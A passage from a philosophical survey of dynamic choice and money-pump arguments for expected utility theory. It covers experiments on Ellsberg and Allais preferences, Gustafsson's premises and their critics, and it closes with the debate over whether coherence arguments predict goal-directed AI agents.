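Experiments can use Ellsberg's urn to test directly whether people follow separability or dynamic consistency. Someone with the usual Ellsberg preferences who learns that the ball isn't yellow must choose between satisfying separability by betting on red and keeping to her plan by betting on black.

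In 2012, Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort reported a dynamic version of the urn experiment, in which participants' choices agreed with separability more often than with dynamic consistency. Bleichrodt and colleagues found the same among ambiguity-averse participants who chose both before and after a signal. Most of these participants violated at least one principle, while most ambiguity-neutral participants satisfied both.

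This fits the Nottingham result and suggests that people tend to reconsider when they learn something. However, people may also change their bets because they learn incorrectly. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* describes an experiment in which more than half of the participants did not revise their beliefs by conditionalisation. A person who learns that the ball isn't yellow and misjudges the new odds may change her bet because of that mistake, whatever her attitude to ambiguity.

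Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, repeated the €40 task in Bari with hidden probabilities. Participants watched a display of squares that kept switching between two colours, and had to guess the odds from the proportions. Of 58 students with a chance of being paid, 57% best fitted expected utility theory, 36% the resolute type, 5% the myopic type and 2% the sophisticated type. Among another 58 who played for hypothetical money, only 24% best fitted the resolute type.

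These figures may be unreliable. In the fitted models, perceived probabilities differ from the true ones by at most 5%. With so little ambiguity, a resolute student should divide the money almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser does, so the two models should fit about equally well. Yet for most students one fits far better than the other, which suggests a problem with the fitting.

### Plans outside the laboratory

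The largest body of evidence comes from people trading with their own money. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) uses brokerage records to compare traders' initial plans with what they later did, and examines the same question in experiments. A 2020 draft reports 190,000 brokerage observations and 940 participants in two experiments. People typically planned to keep taking risks after a gain and stop after a loss, but they cashed in gains early and carried on after losses.

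The brokerage records alone don't prove inconsistency, because a trader may have learned something about the market since making her plan. The experiments show the same pattern, which makes that explanation less likely. But the pattern need not come from the way people weight probabilities. Someone who has just lost money may judge the next gamble by whether it would win the money back, which she had no reason to consider at the start.

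Heimer and colleagues also found that more people accepted a risk when they could commit to their initial plan. This is a sign of foresight, since a person who fully expects to keep to her plan gains nothing from a commitment. Those who accepted the risk without committing and then chased their losses look naive.

People change their plans about money even when there is no risk, as about half of the students did in Halevy's main experiment on dated payments. An earlier trial with fewer students and smaller stakes had very similar results. This kind of impatience can't explain the reversals in York or Rome, where all the draws and choices took place in one session, but it may add to such reversals when a plan has to last for months.

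It's less clear that anyone loses money again and again as the professor does. In 2016 the psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed research on inconsistent preferences and found little evidence that they harm people in practice. People may stop trading after they notice the first loop, and someone proposing trades seldom knows a stranger's preferences well enough to design the right offers. The traders who chase losses show that people can lose money by departing from a plan even when nobody sets out to exploit them.

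### What behaviour can tell us about the remedies

McClennen's proposal requires that people be able to keep to a plan when they would otherwise choose differently. The resolute participants in York and Rome offer some support for this, but less than one might expect from how many there were. A person who counts past risks, as Machina proposed, makes the same choices and bids as a resolute one, and Hey and Lotito treat the two as equivalent. The results therefore don't show whether a student who took the planned gamble had to resist the £30 or never wanted it. The stakes were also small, and passing up £30 for a good chance of £50 is little evidence that someone would turn down an option worth $650,000 more to him.

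The experiments give clearer evidence about foresight. Economists who study saving usually assume that people with shifting preferences predict their own later choices, but only a tenth of the students in York and under a quarter of those in Rome seemed to do so. The pump in which the agent pays at the start to have an offer cancelled depends on the same assumption. It would fail against most of the students in York because they wouldn't see the offer as a threat. Many of them would be easier targets for the trader with two offers, who needs customers who make a plan and then drop it.

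These results don't settle which way of choosing is rational, because the number of people who use a method doesn't determine whether it is right. We also can't rank the types by how well they do without deciding whether to measure by their earlier or their later preferences. Hey and Panaccione raise this difficulty when they suggest that a resolute majority might reduce the need for the state to intervene in decisions such as saving for a pension. They say this holds only if people's first preferences are their true ones, and they don't claim to know whether that is so.

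## Does exploitability show that the preferences are irrational?

Defenders of money-pump arguments want to show that the preferences are irrational even in someone who never meets a trader, so the arguments don't depend on how often people actually lose money. The agent that squares probabilities pays $9,000 to have a free swap cancelled, but it takes several premises to conclude from this payment that the agent's preferences are irrational.

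### The premises

In the general pump against violations of independence, an agent that prefers X to Y but YpC to XpC pays a small fee so that nobody will later offer it X in exchange for Y. Gustafsson concludes that its preferences are irrational from these premises:

1. Foresight: at every point it can reach without making an irrational move, a rational agent chooses rationally, and it relies on this when it plans.
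2. Separability: what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still happen from there.
3. A small margin: an agent that prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after some small deduction.
4. Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free by turning down every offer.
5. Possibility: the agent could face this tree, and could follow any of the plans in it.
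6. No luck: if certain preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The first three premises imply that the agent ought to pay, because it foresees that it would otherwise take X. But paying would violate unexploitability. The agent therefore can't satisfy all the requirements in this tree, and the no-luck premise implies that its preferences are irrational even if it never faces the tree.

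Hammond's theorem covers every finite tree, but this argument needs only one possible tree for each violation of independence. Unexploitability is also a modest demand, because the agent only has to avoid paying for what it already has. It doesn't have to end up with the plan it liked best at the start.

### Trees in which each recommended move ends the game

Gustafsson limits the foresight premise to points that the agent can reach without an irrational move, because ordinary backward induction assumes more. In 2000, Rabinowicz devised a pump that works on a professor with foresight. The dean makes offers in three rounds. Each time he offers the contract that the professor prefers to the professor's current one, charging $20 only for the return to the full professorship. If the professor refuses, the dean repeats the offer in the next round. In the last round, the professor will accept any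 offer. Working backwards, he sees that accepting the first offer leads him back to the full professorship, $20 poorer, while refusing it leads to the associate post. He prefers the full professorship even with the $20 loss, so he makes all three trades.

To reach this conclusion, the professor must predict what he would do after refusing the first offer. But if the reasoning is correct, refusing would be irrational, and someone who has just acted irrationally has less reason to trust himself in the next round. His expectations could also support refusing, if he expects that after accepting the first offer he would make a mistake and end up with the assistant post. Accepting would then be irrational, so he expects a mistake only after he has already made one, and it is hard to say that rationality forbids this.

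*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the problem by using the dean's other scheme, in which the professor pays $20 at the start to be left alone. Each move that backward induction recommends in that scheme ends the series. The pump against violations of independence works the same way, since either paying the fee or accepting X ends it.

For such trees, a proof by contradiction can replace the usual reasoning, and it needs no assumption about what the agent would do after a mistake. Suppose the agent can pay $9,000 to cancel the swap to B, and that it would be rational not to pay. If it doesn't pay and the ticket is low, it has made no irrational move, so it still chooses rationally and takes B. It can rely on this before the draw, so it knows that not paying gives it L2, worth 0.9901, when it could have had 0.991. Not paying is therefore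 irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that paying is obviously the right move for someone who expects to accept the later offer. This seems correct, but it means that the first choice isn't irrational. If anything is irrational, it must be the preferences that make the payment sensible.

### Which versions of independence follow

This argument supports only the weak version of independence. The other versions need further assumptions:

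| Version | What it rules out | Added assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Preferring A to B, but BpC to ApC | None |
| For constant outcomes | Preferring ApC to BpC, but BpD to ApD | The same chances of worse prizes are worse |
| Strong | Preferring A to B, but not ApC to BpC | Completeness, transitivity, and that a lottery gets worse if one of its prizes does |
| Biconditional | Ranking ApC and BpC in any way that differs from the ranking of A and B | The same as for the strong version, and that any deduction makes a lottery worse |

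The weak version can't replace the strong one among the axioms of expected utility theory. Gustafsson proves this in his earlier paper with a deliberately implausible rule. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that follows this rule satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and the first two versions in the table. It prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But it violates the strong version, because it assigns zero value both to a 50-50 lottery between a good and a cancelling outcome and to one between a neutral and a cancelling outcome.

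Expected utility theory therefore needs the strong version, and the argument for that version assumes completeness. In the earlier paper, Gustafsson thought that arguments of this kind probably couldn't establish completeness. In his book he gives such an argument, but it requires an extra principle of caution about options the agent can't compare. He grants that the argument would fail if rationality required people to keep to their plans unless they prefer to deviate.

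For continuity, he offers only a near money pump. Someone who won't accept any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove even the smallest such risk. A trader can collect the money with only a tiny chance of having to give anything in return, but the chance is never zero.

McClennen conjectured that, given separability and reduction, a trader could exploit any violation of the standard axioms. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, a Cornell dissertation from 2000, cast doubt on this by showing that some rules violate the axioms without being exploitable. Gustafsson can accept this result because he uses dominance principles as well as money pumps, but it means that exploitability alone doesn't lead to expected utility theory.

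### A pump for Allais and Ellsberg preferences

People with Allais preferences who are indifferent between A and B still violate the version of independence for constant outcomes, and Gustafsson designed the money pump with the coin toss for them. The same construction works with Ellsberg's urn.

Recall that an agent using the maxmin rule values a bet on black at nothing, red and red-or-yellow at $33.33 each, and black-or-yellow at $66.67. Suppose that a fair coin decides which bet it holds: black on heads, or red-or-yellow on tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to exchange black for red, or red-or-yellow for black-or-yellow, for $2. The agent will accept either offer. Before the toss, the trader offers to stay away for $1. The first amount in each cell below is what the agent gets on heads, and the second is what it gets on tails:

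| | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing every offer | $0 / $100 | $100 / $0 | $0 / $100 |
| Buying after the toss | $98 / −$2 | −$2 / $98 | −$2 / $98 |
| Paying $1 before the toss | −$1 / $99 | $99 / −$1 | −$1 / $99 |

Each plan wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other, whatever the colour of the ball. So every plan gives an even chance of the prize before the toss, regardless of what is in the urn, and the plans differ only in cost. The agent foresees that it will otherwise spend $2, so it pays the $1. It then has $1 less than if it had refused everything, for every combination of coin and colour.

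The comparison of the two fees relies on reduction. Gustafsson doesn't list reduction as a premise because he defines lotteries by their overall probabilities. An agent that reasons backwards from the last stage would turn down the opening offer. With the Allais lotteries, it expects to gain from the $5,000 trade whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it has no reason to prevent the trade in either case. With the urn, an agent that reasons backwards from a rectangular set also turns down the opening offer, but only because its set includes distributions in which the number of black balls depends on the coin. Neither agent suffers a sure loss. Each pays after the toss and ends up with the same overall chances as before, less the fee.

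### Rare traders and impossible trees

Most people will never meet someone who knows their preferences and can arrange a tree like these. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to get into, much as some philosophers deny that moral blame can depend on luck. He doesn't claim that violating independence usually has bad effects, so he can accept that such preferences might do good on the whole, or that competition between traders would drive down their fees.

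The no-luck premise establishes little by itself, since almost any trait would cost its owner money in some possible situation. The premise applies only if the agent has violated a requirement of rationality, so the argument needs unexploitability to be such a requirement. It also covers only agents who remain rational throughout. Maher's drinker loses whatever happens, but he is drunk and judging badly by the time he accepts the second bet, so the premise doesn't imply that his sober opinion was irrational.

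To refuse the trade and turn down B after a low ticket, the agent would need a defence of resolute choice. Avoiding people who offer trades wouldn't help, because the swap may be part of the lottery's rules. An agent that would never pay for what it prefers would be safe from every money pump, but it is hard to see what its preferences would then consist in.

The possibility premise is less secure when outcomes include facts about the alternatives. In an example from Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome if those are his only options, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. If his only options are mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would then make him a coward. Suppose he also ranks mountaineering above "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". His preferences then form a cycle, but nobody can offer him a choice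 between those two outcomes, so nobody can pump him.

Gustafsson answers that the man may care about cowardice but not about the alternative as such, so we should describe the outcome as "staying at home without being a coward", which someone could offer him alongside mountaineering. If the Allais prizes are just sums of money, anyone with enough money could set up the tree, so the difficulty doesn't arise. It does arise for people who say that missing out on a million changes how good or bad it is to win nothing.

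### Whether the better plan was available

In one of the trees Briggs uses, the agent passes up money instead of paying it. Before choosing between L1 and L2, it can accept a bonus, say $5,000 on every ticket, but then it will be told whether the ticket is low. If it accepts and the ticket is low, it will choose L2. L2 with the bonus is worth about 0.995, which is less than L1 without the bonus, so the agent declines the bonus and takes L1. It could have had both L1 and the bonus by accepting and then choosing L1 whatever it was told.

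Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that it is irrational to follow a dominated plan when the plan that dominates it is available, but she denies that the dominating plan is available here. She argues that sophisticated choice makes most sense if we think of an agent as a series of selves who each decide only for themselves. An earlier self can reward a later one or remove some of its options, but can't choose for it. So there is no time at which any self can choose L1 with the bonus. Briggs holds that a plan can be available even if it isn't available at any single time, because the agent can make each move when it comes up. Gustafsson likewise counts a plan as available if the agent can follow it intentionally.

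Buchak replies by imagining two people with this agent's preferences. The first decides about the bonus without knowing whether the ticket is low, and the second chooses the lottery after finding out. They also end up without the bonus, although both would prefer L1 with it. On the usual view in game theory, this is unfortunate but neither person has been irrational. On a minority view, they ought to settle on a joint plan and each carry out their part. If two selves of one agent did that, they would be choosing resolutely and would get the bonus. So either the selves can coordinate and the agent gets the better plan, or they can't and neither self has been irrational.

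This defends each choice well, but it defends the preferences less convincingly. An expected utility maximiser has no more control over its later selves, but it never needs any. As Steele pointed out, only the preferences prevent the agent from carrying out the better plan. Buchak replies to this version of the argument that the agent doesn't prefer anything that is worse by its own standards. It prefers L1 with the bonus to L1 without it, but can't get what it prefers. She accepts that anyone who endorses sophisticated choice and regards dominated plans as irrational must reject her theory, but she thinks those two views fit together badly.

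### What the loss is a sign of

Many defenders of Dutch book arguments say that the lost money only illustrates an existing inconsistency. Gustafsson similarly writes that the exploitation signals irrationality, however small the amount. We can identify the professor's inconsistency without mentioning money. If he could have any of the three contracts, he would prefer another to whichever one he picked.

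The agent that squares probabilities has no such trouble with a single choice. Before the draw, it wants to end up with A if the ticket is low, but it knows that it will prefer B once it has seen a low ticket. These attitudes conflict only if a plan must become better when its result on one branch is replaced by something the agent would prefer on reaching that branch, and someone who rejects independence denies this. To persuade such a person, one would have to show that the payment itself is a reason to reject the preferences.

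The philosopher Johanna Thoma has asked what would justify the premises of such arguments. According to Gustafsson, she distinguishes two standards. The first is that an agent should at each moment pursue the prospect it then prefers among those still available, which supports backward induction. The second is that it should do well by its preferences among the prospects available at the start, which supports Hammond's principle that it should end up with the plan it would have chosen from all of them at once. Neither standard supports both principles. After a low ticket, the agent that squares probabilities should take B under the first standard and keep the million under the second.

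Gustafsson sees no reason not to adopt both standards, and argues that since they never conflict for expected utility maximisers, a conflict for anyone else means that person's preferences are at fault. But a conflict between two standards need not be the fault of the person they apply to. A rule to obey one's mother and a rule to obey one's father never conflict for children whose parents agree, but a child whose parents disagree has done nothing wrong. Gustafsson could reply that the child doesn't cause the disagreement, whereas the agent's own way of weighing risks produces the conflict. Even so, we would still need a reason to accept both standards.

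Thoma's objection applies most directly to the earlier paper. There, Gustafsson assumes that an agent should not follow a plan at any point she can reach if she prefers another plan available at that point. Someone who prefers A to B but BpC to ApC violates this in a tree with just one chance event and one choice. If she would choose A, she is following a plan she initially likes less than the alternative. If she would choose B, she will be following the plan she likes less when she reaches the choice. She doesn't lose any money, so the argument counts against her only if her plan must satisfy both her initial and her later preferences.

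In the book's money pump, the agent that pays $9,000 does worse than it could have, judged by both its earlier and its later preferences. We can therefore say that something has gone wrong without deciding which preferences count.

Both arguments still rely on separability, and Machina objects that this premise begs the question. It does beg the question against him, but not against someone who regards the agent as a series of selves, each choosing afresh. That person accepts separability and has to reject unexploitability instead. Anyone who keeps the general violation of independence must reject at least one of the six premises, but different critics can reject different ones.

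### The price of violating independence

Buchak doesn't claim that her theory has no drawbacks. Briggs objects that it makes the value of one part of a plan depend on the rest of the plan. For the agent that squares probabilities, changing A to B on tickets 1–11 lowers the value of the lottery by 0.0099 if the other tickets pay a million, but raises it by 0.0079 if they pay nothing. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities gains 0.09 in both cases. The maximiser can therefore decide about tickets 1–11 once and use the answer in any larger problem, while the other agent has to consider the whole lottery each time.

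Buchak thinks that her agents also have natural ways of simplifying their decisions, though she concedes that her method has the practical disadvantage described in the objection. This disadvantage may be serious for people with little time to decide, but a method that is difficult to use can still be correct.

Richard Pettigrew has found a kind of sure loss that doesn't involve a sequence of choices. Suppose that a bet on heads and a bet on tails each give 100 units of utility if they win and nothing otherwise, while not betting gives 50 units for certain. Pettigrew treats the value an agent assigns to an act as an estimate of what the act will yield, and adds up the squared errors. The totals are the same whichever way the coin lands:

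| | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | No bet | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that squares probabilities | 25 | 25 | 50 | 6,250 |
| Expected utility maximiser | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |

In Buchak's view, this is another drawback of her theory but not a sign of irrationality. The agent doesn't choose a dominated act, since it declines to bet. It also cares more about accuracy about bad results than good ones, so it would not add up the errors in this way. And decision theory is meant to rank acts by how well they serve a person's ends, and the values it uses to do this need not be estimates. One can accept this last reply without taking a view on separability.

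If extra concern for the worst outcomes is a reasonable way to pursue one's ends, an occasional fee in an unusual decision tree is a small loss. But the size of the loss matters only to someone who already accepts that the attitude is reasonable. On Gustafsson's premises, even a one-cent fee would show that the attitude is irrational.

### Infinite series of offers

An expected utility maximiser who likes money can be exploited even though her preferences are clearly rational. This counts against treating exploitation as a sign of irrationality. Suppose a trader offers her $1, then another $1, and so on without end, faster and faster, so that infinitely many offers fit into an hour. She can stop at any point and keep what she has received, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay an extra $1. Taking one more dollar always looks better than stopping, yet if she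 never stops, she ends up poorer than if she had refused the first offer.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed such cases in 2004. According to Gustafsson, they hold that an agent who can neither bind herself nor influence her later choices is rationally required to accept every offer and take the loss. He replies with another proof by contradiction. Suppose rationality requires her to accept every offer. At the first offer, she would foresee accepting all the others and losing a dollar, so she would do better to refuse. Rationality therefore can't require her to accept them all, and this argument doesn't assume that she can bind herself.

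To show that rationality doesn't even permit accepting every offer, he needs a more cautious form of backward induction. Under this rule, it is irrational to choose an option that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to. If it were permissible to accept all the later offers, accepting the first would be irrational under this rule.

Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should refuse the first offer. A plan to stop after a thousand dollars would be arbitrary, and on reaching that amount she would have no more reason to stop than before. But by refusing, she passes up a thousand dollars she could have had. Since her preferences are clearly rational, he concludes that forgoing a sure benefit can't in general be a sign of irrationality, and that only paying for what one could have kept is such a sign.

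By this standard, the agent that declines the $5,000 bonus in Briggs's tree hasn't yet shown itself to be irrational. This is an odd distinction, because the same agent would pay $5,000 in a slightly different tree for the same reason. In the earlier paper, Gustafsson considers another way to protect expected utility maximisers, which is to apply the stricter standard only where the number of alternatives is finite. Neither restriction weakens the case against the agent that squares probabilities, since that agent loses $9,000 in a tree with two choice points.

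### The debate about AI agents

Some writers on AI safety have used arguments of this kind to predict that capable AI agents will behave as if they maximised expected utility, because they would otherwise follow dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem shows this. A critic in the comments compared the objection to denying that voting has impossibility theorems because people can dispute the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. The reply was that the post used "coherence theorem" as earlier authors had defined it. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, makes the disputed claim precise and proves that it is false in general. For example, the resolute agent can keep its Allais preferences and avoid every dominated plan in a tree it knows in advance.

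There may still be some pressure towards expected utility even if no theorem guarantees the result. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends such a claim against the AI researcher Rohin Shah. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, offers a result for an agent that cares about the state of the world at some final time and whose actions fully determine what happens. That setting can't test independence because it has no chance events. Whether AI agents will come to satisfy the axiom depends on how developers train them and the situations they meet, and Gustafsson's argument deliberately leaves such facts out.
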